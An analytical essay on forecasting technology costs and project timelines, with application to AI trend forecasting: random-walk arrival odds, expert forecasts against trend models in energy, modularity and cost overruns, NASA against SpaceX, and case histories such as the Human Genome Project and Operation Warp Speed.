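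### The chance of arriving early

Volatility in cost makes it uncertain when a technology will reach a given cost. Suppose two technologies each need a tenfold cost reduction, and one improves at a log rate of 0.10 a year and the other at 0.50. The line above gives them volatilities of 0.096 and 0.40.

A tenfold reduction is a distance of a = ln 10, or 2.303, in log cost. If progress follows a random walk with drift, and moves continuously instead of in yearly steps, the time it takes to reach the target for the first time follows an *inverse Gaussian distribution*. The expected wait is a/r. The chance of arriving within T years is

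Φ((rT − a)/(K√T)) + e^(2ra/K²) × Φ(−(rT + a)/(K√T))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first term is the chance that the cost is at or below the target at time T. The second adds the cases in which it reached the target earlier and then rose again.

The expected wait is 23.0 years for the slow technology and 4.6 years for the fast one, so arriving at least a third early means arriving within 15.4 years or 3.07 years. By then, each technology is expected to have covered 1.535 of the 2.303 it needs, and the remaining 0.768 must come from luck. The slow technology's accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 0.096 × √15.4, or 0.38, so it needs about two standard deviations of good luck. The fast technology's have a standard deviation of 0.40 × √3.07, or 0.70, so it needs about 1.1. The two terms are therefore 2.1% + 0.5% for the slow technology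 and 13.7% + 3.9% for the fast one.

| | Slow technology | Fast technology |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait | 23.0 years | 4.6 years |
| Even-chance date | 22.6 years | 4.3 years |
| Standard deviation of the wait | 4.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Chance of arriving at least a third early | 2.5% | 17.6% |
| Chance of arriving at least a third late | 6% | 17% |

The fast technology's date is less uncertain in years but more uncertain as a share of the wait. Even with no breakthrough or change in the underlying rate, the technology has about a one-in-six chance of reaching its target at least a third sooner than the trend predicts, and about the same chance of taking at least a third longer. The relative uncertainty is larger for nearer targets. If the technology only needs to halve its cost, the expected wait is 1.4 years, with a standard deviation of 0.9 years.

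These percentages are calculated as if the rate were known, but it is always an estimate. With ten yearly changes in the record, the standard error of the estimated rate is K/√10. Within two standard errors, the fast technology's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.75, so the expected wait could be 3 to 9 years. For the slow technology, the range is 14 to 59 years. This uncertainty is larger than the uncertainty from year-to-year shocks.

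The calculation also assumes that shocks are independent, although they tended to persist in the hindcasts. Raising both volatilities by 38% roughly reproduces the doubled squared errors and increases the chances of arriving a third early to about 9% and 28%. If the fast technology were instead as steady as transistors, with a volatility of 0.24, its chance in the original calculation would be 4%.

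A forecaster extrapolating an AI trend from a short record should expect large errors in either direction. A milestone that arrives well before the date the trend predicts is weak evidence that progress has accelerated, unless several others have also arrived well ahead of trend.

### Experts against trends

Energy researchers have checked surveys of outside experts against both trend forecasts and later prices.

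*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. It compared ranges that experts had given in earlier surveys with ranges from four statistical models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Their middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre linked to the project.

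But the models were also too cautious. For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts from both methods were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six results partly reflect the same event. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead, and the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in general.

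In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 wind energy specialists how far costs would fall (*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 2016). The specialists' middle estimate was a fall of 24–30% by 2030, and they gave a 10% chance to a fall of more than 40%. Within five years, actual costs had dropped below even the low-cost estimates that the specialists had given a 10% chance, according to *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) from Berkeley Lab, a US government research centre that helped run the survey. The lab noted that virtually all other forecasts from around 2015 had been wrong too.

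The team surveyed 140 experts again in 2020. They expected wind energy costs to fall 37–49% by 2050, to half the level the 2015 group had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). This time the high-cost estimates allowed for a near-term rise.

The largest miss was for solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with the kind of energy-economy model that informs the UN's climate panel. The projections averaged a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which made systems 80% cheaper over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

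The modellers called these figures projections rather than forecasts, because they show what would follow from a set of assumptions about policy and technology. But some of the assumptions were guesses about technical limits. Many models included a *floor cost*, a price below which solar power could never fall, and actual prices repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues found no empirical support for such floors. They point out that a forecast published in 2010 using plain Wright's law predicted the 2020 solar cost much more accurately than any of these models did.

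Social pressure may also discourage experts from forecasting steep price falls. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall within ten years, although solar prices had already fallen that much in a decade. Experts seem to do better when asked about something other than price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes earlier research in which experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much customising it needed, both of which are associated with slower improvement. The researchers converted the ratings into cost ranges, which overlapped 83–100% with the later costs of solar and onshore wind.

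Outsiders are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that US forecasts of nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Costs were rising, so people who expected them to fall or stay level were too optimistic. In each of these cases, the experts gave too little weight to the measured trend. That is a reason to move an outsider's forecast toward the trend, whichever direction that is, but only where somebody has measured one.

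Solar and wind beat their trends in the 2010s, but that is a poor reason to move a trend forecast earlier, because the 53 technologies in the hindcasts showed no such tendency over the first 11 years. Using solar as the model for AI means picking, with hindsight, one of the technologies that surprised people most.

### What has happened to prices since

Battery prices have continued to fall faster than forecasters expected. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. The forecasts put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but packs reached that price in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) likewise reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

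The battery data also show how extending an exponential too far can mislead. Packs have become 28% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has grown by 60% a year. If both trends continued until 2050, production would double more than 17 times and a pack would cost about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The article's own estimate for 2050 is $27, which takes only about four doublings from the 2024 price. The forecast therefore depends much more on how soon production growth slows than on the learning rate.

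Wind costs later rose. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, used offshore wind as its example of overconfident cost projections and reported that costs had also risen moderately for solar and onshore wind projects. Berkeley Lab had suggested in 2021 that low interest rates and cheap materials might explain part of the earlier fall. Neither is a technical improvement, and both can reverse. Some of the experts' error in 2015 may therefore have come from failing to foresee these conditions, which tells us little about how well they understood wind turbines.

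Space launch is an example of a trend that sped up. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) found that launch costs have followed Wright's law closely since the start of the space age, but that each doubling of cumulative output has brought a larger saving since about 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost of lifting a kilogram to orbit will fall from roughly $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year. Extrapolating the pre-2010 record would have led a forecaster to expect slower progress, but extrapolating only the later years assumes that the larger savings will continue.

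### Where the method stops working

Farmer and Lafond's error bars reflect such breaks, because their data contain several. But the way they selected technologies probably makes the error bars too narrow. They tested whether each technology had improved over its entire record, including the years that their hindcasts predicted, and dropped those that failed. A technology that improved for six years and then stalled for twenty would probably have been dropped, but a forecaster in the sixth year could not have known to leave it out.

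The 13 excluded technologies include crude oil, petrol, sugar, maize and nuclear electricity. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database is also biased, because it draws on curves that earlier researchers thought worth publishing. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Fossil fuels cost about the same as 140 years ago, and the cost of capturing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. Before extending a trend, a forecaster needs a long enough record to show that the technology is among the minority whose costs fall. The sample also includes few technologies similar to AI. About three-quarters of the 53 are chemicals, plastics and metals, and the chemical data end by 1972.

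An S-curve, in which growth starts fast and later flattens, allows for a trend that ends, but it is hard to fit because its early part looks almost the same as an exponential. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, found biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves. The solar models also built in a limit ahead of the evidence, in the form of floor costs, which made their forecasts worse.

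Trends in a technology's use are less reliable than trends in its cost. In the same paper as their cost forecasts, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Solar is far short of 20% with a year to go, although its price has fallen for most of the time since the forecast. Installation and other costs also fall more slowly than module prices, so the price of a whole system falls less than the price of its modules. An AI forecaster faces a similar gap between a cheaper or better model and a finished system that people can use at work.

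Another advantage of cost over capability is that halving it means the same thing at any level. A benchmark score lacks this property, because a system that scores 60 out of 100 cannot double its score. Farmer and Lafond kept to unit costs partly because they could compare them across technologies. Even so, some of their data were hard to compare over time, because the products themselves changed. For example, a television set from the end of a record is much better than one from the start.

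A time horizon, unlike a benchmark score, can double repeatedly. But the relation between speed and volatility comes from data on costs, and applying it to time horizons assumes that it carries over. Raising the target from tenfold to hundredfold also doubles the expected wait in the arrival calculation, so a disagreement over how much capability a job requires can move the date by as much as a large error in the trend.

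## Checking whether the work repeats itself

A measured trend shows how fast a technology has improved, but to judge whether a new project will go quickly, a forecaster also needs some idea of why. One likely reason is repetition. Builders assemble a solar farm from thousands of identical panels, each of which can be made, tested and replaced separately. Projects like this are *modular*, while most nuclear plants and large dams are *bespoke*, meaning designed for a single place and purpose.

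### How repeating a unit saves time

Builders get faster with practice. In Wright's aircraft data, each doubling of production cut the labour time per aircraft by 20%. At that rate, if the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours of work, the hundredth takes about 230. A one-off project has no later units, so its builder never gets this speedup.

Repetition also exposes mistakes sooner. Flyvbjerg (2021) argues in *Four Ways to Scale Up* that people are bad at getting things right the first time but good at experimenting and learning. A modular builder can make a few units and correct the design before building the rest. Faults also stay small because each unit depends only weakly on the others. If a solar panel cracks, an engineer can replace it without redesigning the farm.

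Crews can also work on many units at once, which saves the most time when each unit is useful by itself. Suppose a project has ten units, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready on time. A bridge that needs all ten spans would have a 35% chance of opening on time, while a solar farm that can open with nine of its ten sections would have a 74% chance.

Tesla designed its Nevada battery factory as 21 blocks, so that production could start in one block while crews built the next. Construction began in late 2014, and the first section was making batteries for homes by the third quarter of 2015. Flyvbjerg says that a project of this size normally takes five to seven years to begin operating. But by July 2016 Tesla had completed only three blocks, so the factory opened early but was far from finished. A forecaster would have to decide whether to count the start of production or the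 completion of the whole factory.

Flyvbjerg's other main example is a school-building programme in Nepal, which he helped to plan for the Danish aid agency. Villages chose from a few standard designs, depending on the slope of the site, and the programme built 20,000 schools and classrooms. It covered 19 of the country's 75 districts in its first year or so and finished years ahead of schedule by his account, though he is not a neutral source on his own project. The planners chose not to start every school at once, because that much building would have overheated Nepal's small economy. Even a project made of many identical units can only build them as fast as the supply of shared labour, materials and money allows.

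### Why tangled designs improve slowly

Modularity may also affect how fast the unit itself improves. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the cost of the parts that depend on it. In the simplest version, every part affects *d* parts, counting itself, and each attempt at improvement has three steps:

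1. Pick a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that part and every part it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose each new cost is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, and every part's cost has already fallen to 0.1. If the chosen part affects only itself, its new cost is lower one time in ten. If two parts must change together, their new total is below the old total of 0.2 one time in 50. For three parts, the new total is lower about one time in 220. The gap widens as the technology gets better. Once each part costs 0.01, the chances are one in 100, one in 5,000 and about one in 220,000.

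McNerney and colleagues showed that, after many attempts, the total cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. It equals 1 in the example above and is higher when cheaper versions are rarer. If attempts grow in proportion to cumulative production, the result is Wright's law with w = 1/(γd). The solar panel value of 0.38 would then mean that γd is about 2.6. The next table assumes that γ is 1, and its last column also assumes that attempts double every two years.

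| Parts that change together (d) | Cost cut per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed for a tenfold cost cut | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many | 7 |
| 2 | 29% | 100 times as many | 13 |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times as many | 20 |
| 5 | 13% | 100,000 times as many | 33 |

The formula does not include the total number of parts. A technology with more parts takes longer to reach its long-run rate, but that rate depends on how many parts have to change together.

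In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. Engineers can improve a part by redesigning either that part or another that affects it, and the easiest option is the redesign that affects the fewest parts. Over time, the part whose easiest redesign affects the most parts comes to make up most of the cost, and it determines how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues call the number of parts affected by that redesign the *design complexity*, and it replaces d in the formula.

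They also simulated designs with seven parts. The cost fell fairly steadily when four parts tied for slowest to improve, but when one part was much slower than the rest, the cost stalled for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Bottlenecks could explain why some technologies improve in jumps, but not why faster-improving technologies were more erratic in Farmer and Lafond's data, since a bottleneck slows improvement.

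McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing engineers' charts of which parts depend on which with the technologies' past rates of improvement, but they did not run this test. The results would be hard to interpret because nobody can easily measure γ separately, so a technology might be slow to improve because its design is tangled or because its parts are hard to improve. Their model also assumes that inventors try changes at random, whereas real engineers use what they know. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that this model and its predecessors leave out the exchange between science and technology. The formula cannot yet supply a rate for a particular technology, so it is best treated as a reason to ask how much of a system must change at once.

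### How one delay causes others

Interdependence also matters within a single project, because a late task can hold up the tasks that depend on it. Project managers usually watch the *critical path*, the chain of activities with no slack, where any delay pushes back the finishing date. Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, studied 323 schedules of 100 to 16,000 activities each, from 77 construction projects worth more than $10 billion in total. Larger schedules had a smaller share of their activities on the critical path. The fitted curve implies that a schedule ten times as large has about one-sixth the share.

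To explain this, they modelled how planners refine a schedule by replacing an activity with two that run either in parallel or in sequence. The more often planners choose parallel work, the faster the critical path shrinks as a share of the schedule. The model correctly predicts that the share falls as schedules grow, but by too little. With the amount of parallel work they estimated for real projects, a schedule ten times larger should still have at least a third of the smaller one's share.

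They then asked how far delays travel. A delay passes from one activity to the next only if it is longer than the slack between them. Suppose this happens for a fraction *p* of the links, and each activity has *k* others waiting directly for it, on average. One late activity then delays about p × k others. If that number is below one, the chain usually dies out. If it is above one, the delay can spread through much of the project, as an infection spreads through a population. The threshold is therefore

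p = 1/k

Delays can spread widely once half the links pass them on if two activities wait on each one, or once a quarter do if four wait. In the construction data, fewer than 1% of activities in projects below their threshold ran late enough to use up all their slack. Above the threshold, the share rose gradually, to 15% in the worst cases. The size of the critical path did not predict the share of delayed activities. Vazquez (2026), in a book about how networks grow, concludes that a project's tendency to run late depends on its whole network of activities.

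The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers calculated *p* and the share of delayed activities from the same recorded delays, so a badly delayed project will tend to score high on both. A stronger test would be to estimate *p* from the first half of a project and use it to predict delays in the second half.

If the threshold is real, extra parallel crews can make a tightly linked project more fragile. In the model, splitting an activity into two parallel ones gives each of them all the original's links, which raises the average number of links and lowers the threshold. Separate units avoid much of this because few links run between them.

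But repetition gives less protection when all the units share a weakness. *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (2026) concerns activities that one cause can delay together, such as those waiting for the same supplier. For one-off projects such as a new aircraft, nobody can realistically estimate the joint probabilities of such delays. The proposed method instead uses managers' judgments of which activities share a dependency and how long the delay could be to find the groups whose delay would do the most damage. Building copies of a standard unit creates such a group, because a fault in the design will appear in every copy.

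### Modular projects against all the others

The largest test of modularity uses the cost data on 11,011 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not find an accepted way to measure how modular a project is, so they divided their 23 project types into two groups. They classed solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular by nature and put the rest in the other group.

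| | Modular | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 612 | 10,399 |
| Mean cost overrun | 12% | 54% |
| Share more than 50% over budget | 8.3% | 18.7% |
| Tail parameter α | 2.63 | 0.97 |

On these figures, modular projects have smaller overruns and a much thinner tail. But the four modular types are also the four with the lowest mean overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked the types by overrun, noticed that the ones with small overruns looked modular, and then classified the best four as the modular group. Four types picked at random from the 23 would have a 1 in 8,855 chance of being the best four, so the match would be strong evidence if the researchers had made their list before seeing the results. If they made it from the ranking, the comparison is weak evidence, because the four types with the lowest overruns will always have lower overruns than the rest.

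One point in their favour is that *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) named wind, solar, transmission and pipelines as examples of a repeatable approach, alongside car making and container shipping, four years before the test. But Flyvbjerg had been collecting overrun data for about two decades by then, so the list wasn't made blind to the data.

The mix of projects in each group is another problem. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and solar farms only 41. IT, with its few extreme overruns, makes up just over half of the non-modular group. Without IT, that group's mean overrun falls from 54% to 33%, which halves the gap between the groups. The 2,086 road projects, which count as non-modular, had a mean overrun of 15%, against 14% for pipelines, and about 10% of each type went more than 50% over budget.

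Size may also explain some of the difference. Hurley reports that in the separate data on 662 energy projects, the risk of rising costs was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts. Most solar and wind farms are far smaller than that. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked that project size and duration did not create the fat tails in their data, but they ran those checks mainly on the 23 separate types. The checks therefore do not establish that the two groups differ because of modularity rather than size.

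The energy data support part of the ranking. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that nobody should fully accept a theory based on one dataset and one study, and they want other researchers to repeat the test. They also tested only cost. Forecasting a date requires evidence about time, which the comparison between NASA and the rocket company SpaceX provides.

### Fast but late

Ansar and Flyvbjerg compared 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 with 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021. They call NASA's approach bespoke because NASA designed many missions as one-offs. SpaceX developed a family of rockets with shared designs, flew them often, reused them and upgraded them a step at a time. The number of missions varies by row because some records were incomplete.

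| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time from decision or contract to first successful launch | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Missions with data on schedule overruns | 122 | 15 |
| Share late | 9 in 10 | all |
| Mean schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Median schedule overrun | 34.8% | 28.8% |
| Missions with data on cost overruns | 118 | 16 |
| Share over budget | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
| Mean cost overrun | 90.0% | 1.1% |
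| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |

SpaceX took 40% less time, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Yet all 15 of its missions with schedule data ran late. Its average overrun was smaller than NASA's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48), and with only 15 missions the test could easily have missed a real difference.

SpaceX was faster than NASA but still late because it promised much shorter schedules. Dividing each average duration by the average overrun gives rough planned times of 35 months for SpaceX and 52 months for NASA. If SpaceX had promised 52 months, its average mission would have been about three months early. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, deliberately promised short schedules to motivate his staff and attract customers and investors.

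Repetition can therefore make a project fast without making it finish on time, because that also depends on what the builder promised. A forecaster with a 36-month promise from a company like SpaceX should still multiply it by something like the median overrun of 1.29, which gives about 46 months. An outside forecaster with no promise to correct could use the record of actual durations directly.

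The cost figures are harder to compare. NASA's overruns compare the final cost with its own estimate when it committed to the mission, while SpaceX's compare what the customer finally paid with the price in the contract. NASA had moved to fixed-price contracts, under which the supplier bears much of the risk of overspending, so a low overrun for the customer is weak evidence about SpaceX's own costs. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that the difference in baselines probably favours SpaceX. They answer that SpaceX could not have stayed solvent while charging a tenth of its costs. That supports the claim that its prices were low because its costs were low, but not the claim that it kept almost exactly to budget.

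Better evidence of low cost comes from NASA. In 2010 it verified that SpaceX had spent about $390 million developing the Falcon 9 rocket, including $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1. NASA estimated that doing the same work itself would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion.

The NASA and SpaceX missions also differ in more than method. NASA's include space probes that no one had built before, and some date from the 1960s. SpaceX started 40 years later and could draw on what NASA had learned. Ansar and Flyvbjerg also get at least one date wrong. They put Falcon 1's first successful launch in March 2006, but that rocket failed shortly after take-off, and the first success came in September 2008. The comparison is good evidence that SpaceX was faster, but it can't show how much of the speed came from repetition.

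### China's early target

China's solar and wind programme is probably the largest example of repetitive work finishing before its published date. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say only that China met several climate goals early. The best-known is President Xi Jinping's December 2020 pledge that China would have at least 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030. China passed that level in July 2024, more than six years early, after about 36% of the time between the pledge and the deadline.

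However, the goal was not very demanding. China already had about 530 gigawatts at the end of 2020 and had added about 120 that year, which was then a record. If it had kept adding the same amount every year, it would have reached the goal in 2026, more than four years early. About two of the six years came from building faster than the 2020 pace, and the rest came from setting a goal that could be met at a slower pace.

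### Bespoke projects that finished early

Projects can finish early without repeating the same work. Ansar and Flyvbjerg count the Hoover Dam among the bold one-off projects that people romanticise. Its contractors had seven years from April 1931 and handed it over in March 1936, taking 0.70 of the time allowed.

The dam was unique, but much of the work on it was repetitive. Crews raised it as interlocking concrete columns in layers of up to five feet, so they poured many similar blocks. It also helped that Depression unemployment gave the contractors plenty of workers and that crews worked in shifts around the clock. The government had set the deadline, and would have fined the contractors for each day they were late in diverting the river. One famous success doesn't show how often bespoke projects finish early, but it does suggest looking for repetition in a project's work as well as in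 its final product.

Building the Roman Space Telescope involved less repetition, though its main mirror came from an unused telescope that the US spy satellite agency gave to NASA in 2012. Roman narrowly beat both its original schedule commitment and its reset one. The James Webb Space Telescope was 90 months behind its original plan, according to GAO's *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021).

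NASA officials attributed Roman's result mostly to how they managed the mission. It had a cost cap from early in its development, and NASA provided more of the money early on to prevent cash shortages, SpaceNews reported. Staff at every level also weighed cost and schedule alongside technical risk. However, these officials were explaining their own success, and there is no similar telescope built without those measures to compare with Roman.

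NASA had also allowed for problems in Roman's schedule. In March 2024 its inspector general found Roman on track for May 2027 despite hardware faults, underestimated work and poor oversight of subcontractors. The blog Behind the Black complained that Roman was on schedule only because NASA had predicted the overruns. Under reference class forecasting, though, a schedule should allow for likely problems.

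Roman's punctuality is not unusual among NASA's current projects. GAO's *Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) found that only two of 18 major projects in development reported new delays in the past year, totalling two months. That covers a single year, so it is not directly comparable with Ansar and Flyvbjerg's figure of nine late missions in ten, which covers whole projects. Still, most of these projects are one-offs, and they are keeping to dates that NASA set after their preliminary designs. A forecaster who learns that a one-off project's baseline was set late and with ample margin should add much less delay than the project's type alone would suggest.

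## Checking whether better tools, parallel attempts or money can save time

Projects can also go fast without much repetition if their tools improve during the work, several teams try different routes to the same goal, or a customer pays extra for speed. There are famous successes of each kind, but other projects with these advantages ran years late.

### Tools that improve during the work

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA. Its managers told the US Congress that it would finish by the end of 2005 and cost about $3 billion, according to the US genome institute's press release *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). The technology of the early 1990s could have done the job, but it would have taken too much money and time, according to the US Department of Energy page *Human Genome Research*. The managers therefore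 spent much of the early years trying to make mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times more efficient.

For years this strategy made the project look hopelessly late. By October 1998, about halfway to the deadline, laboratories had finished only about 6% of the sequence. They could read about 90 million letters a year, so the rest would have taken another 31 years at that pace. The managers nevertheless moved the finishing date two years earlier, to the end of 2003, because they expected capacity to keep growing. If laboratories start at c letters a year and their capacity grows at a steady log rate g, their output over T years is

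letters read = c × (e^(gT) − 1)/g

To read the remaining 2.8 billion letters in 5.2 years, they needed a g of about 0.56, which means doubling capacity every 15 months. At that rate, they would have read only about a fifth of those letters halfway through the 5.2 years. A forecaster who judges such a project by the share of work completed will predict a finish date that is far too late.

The consortium announced completion on 14 April 2003, an overrun of about 0.8 against the original date and just under 0.9 against the 1998 date. The sequence covered about 99% of the gene-containing regions, with fewer than one error in 10,000 letters. It had fewer than 400 gaps, where the technology of the day could not read the DNA reliably. The managers had allowed for such gaps in 1998, so they did not lower the standard at the end. Researchers did not publish a sequence without gaps, for every chromosome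 except the Y, until 2022. The overrun is about 2.1 against that stricter milestone.

Better tools probably explain only part of the Human Genome Project's speed. Its 1998 targets called for sequencing 500 million letters a year at 25 cents each, up from 90 million at 50 cents, which would have raised annual sequencing spending from about $45 million to $125 million. The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome* describes a parallel effort by a private rival, Celera Genomics. The public laboratories finished a rough draft in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule according to DOE's *Research Goals*, but it is unclear how much of that year was due to the competition.

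The computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture is easier to misread. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of cannonballs. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on so much computer calculation that the journal's referees never fully certified it. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every logical step (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*). He estimated it would take 20 years of work, and the team announced the finished proof on 10 August 2014 (experimentalmath.info, *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*).

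The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture was estimated to take 20 "work-years" and was finished in less than 12 calendar years. This does not show that it finished early, because the estimate measured effort and gave no finishing date. University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof* explained that ten people could do the job in two years. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, puts the actual effort at about 20 work-years, which matches the estimate. The two figures may not be independent, since both are rough estimates by the same person.

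Better tools can help a project without making it finish early. As Hales made the original argument more precise, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared that it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a new way of dividing up the space around the balls, which shifted much of the difficulty from the text to the computer. The final text was about 300 pages. Each week Hales considered whether to improve the proof or translate the existing one, and until shortly before the end he found it better to improve it. Alexey Solovyev, a member of the team, sped up the hardest calculations until they took about 5,000 processor-hours. Without these advances, the work would probably have taken longer than estimated.

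What counts as "finished" matters here too. The team checked every part of the proof, but they checked one part in a different program, and a person translated that result by hand. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project. The proof they checked was a rewritten one, so the 1998 version remains unverified.

Better tools help less when scientists don't know whether the method will work. The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fires 192 lasers at pellets of hydrogen to make their atoms fuse. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* reports that the builders expected to finish in 2002 for about $2.1 billion, and that in 1997 the Department of Energy moved the date to 2004. After serious problems emerged in 1999, the department moved it again, to 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Ignition Facility* reports that the main cause was a project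 team with too little experience managing large projects, though technical problems also remained.

The laboratory completed construction in 2009 at a cost of $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012). Construction began in 1997 and took about 2.4 times as long as planned. Even then, the laboratory had put off installing concrete doors and other radiation shielding, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility*.

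The facility's main scientific goal was *ignition*, the point at which fusion releases more energy than it takes to start the reaction. The government set up a campaign in 2005 to achieve it, and GAO found that the planned end later slipped by a year to September 2012. The campaign ended that month without ignition, and scientists slowed their experiments to investigate why, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012). By 2016 the goal was only to determine whether ignition was possible by 2020, as AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016) reported. The laboratory achieved ignition in December 2022, so the effort begun in 2005 took nearly three times as long as first planned.

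The genome laboratories already knew how to read DNA, so a faster machine helped them finish sooner. At the National Ignition Facility, scientists had to find out why the pellets did not ignite, which they could not learn just by building the laser.

### Parallel attempts and overlapping stages

Running several attempts at once protects a project against the failure of any one of them. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

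1 − (1 − p)^n

Six independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, give an 88% chance of at least one success. That chance is lower if the attempts share a weakness. For example, if the six form three pairs, and the two attempts in each pair always succeed or fail together, there are effectively three attempts and the chance falls to 66%.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, pursued several ways of making bomb material and more than one bomb design in parallel. In 1944 scientists found that plutonium from reactors would start to explode too soon in the simpler design. They turned to a harder one, which a small group had been studying since 1943, and tested it in July 1945. Because the project was secret, it had no public finishing date for judging whether it was early or late.

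The US government's COVID-19 vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, had public targets. It began on 15 May 2020 and supported six vaccines of different types, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Companies combined or overlapped the phases of their trials, and some ran animal studies alongside human trials. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Companies normally wait, because they would have to throw the doses away if the trial failed, but in some cases the government took on that financial risk.

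Some steps still had to come one after another. Every company collected early safety results from a small group before starting a large trial. Before regulators authorised two of the vaccines in December 2020, researchers also monitored volunteers for about two months after their second dose. The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine on 14 December, seven months after the programme began.

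Outsiders had expected a longer wait. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 28 vaccine experts in June and July 2020. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted when ten million people would have received a vaccine in the question *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus*. The table compares both forecasts with Warp Speed's own targets.

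| Forecast or target | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: available to the general public | September–October 2021 | Open to all US adults by 19 April 2021 |
| Metaculus: ten million people vaccinated | September 2021 | 30 January 2021 |
| Warp Speed: first doses | By January 2021 | 14 December 2020 |
| Warp Speed: 300 million doses | January 2021, on one reading | 63.7 million released by 31 January 2021 |

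The experts' date implies an overrun of about 0.65. On Metaculus, the 25th percentile of the forecasts was in March 2021, more than a month after the event. Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020) reported that a panel of professional forecasters saw a 9% chance that a vaccine would be widely available before April 2021. If "widely available" meant open to every adult, the vaccine missed that date by less than three weeks, so the forecasters were narrowly right.

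Some outsiders were less cautious. A forecaster writing in UnHerd recalled telling friends in May 2020 that regulators would probably authorise a vaccine by the end of the year, and predicting in August that 25 million Americans could be vaccinated by about February 2021. People are more likely to recall their forecasts in print when they were right, so this is weak evidence about outsiders in general.

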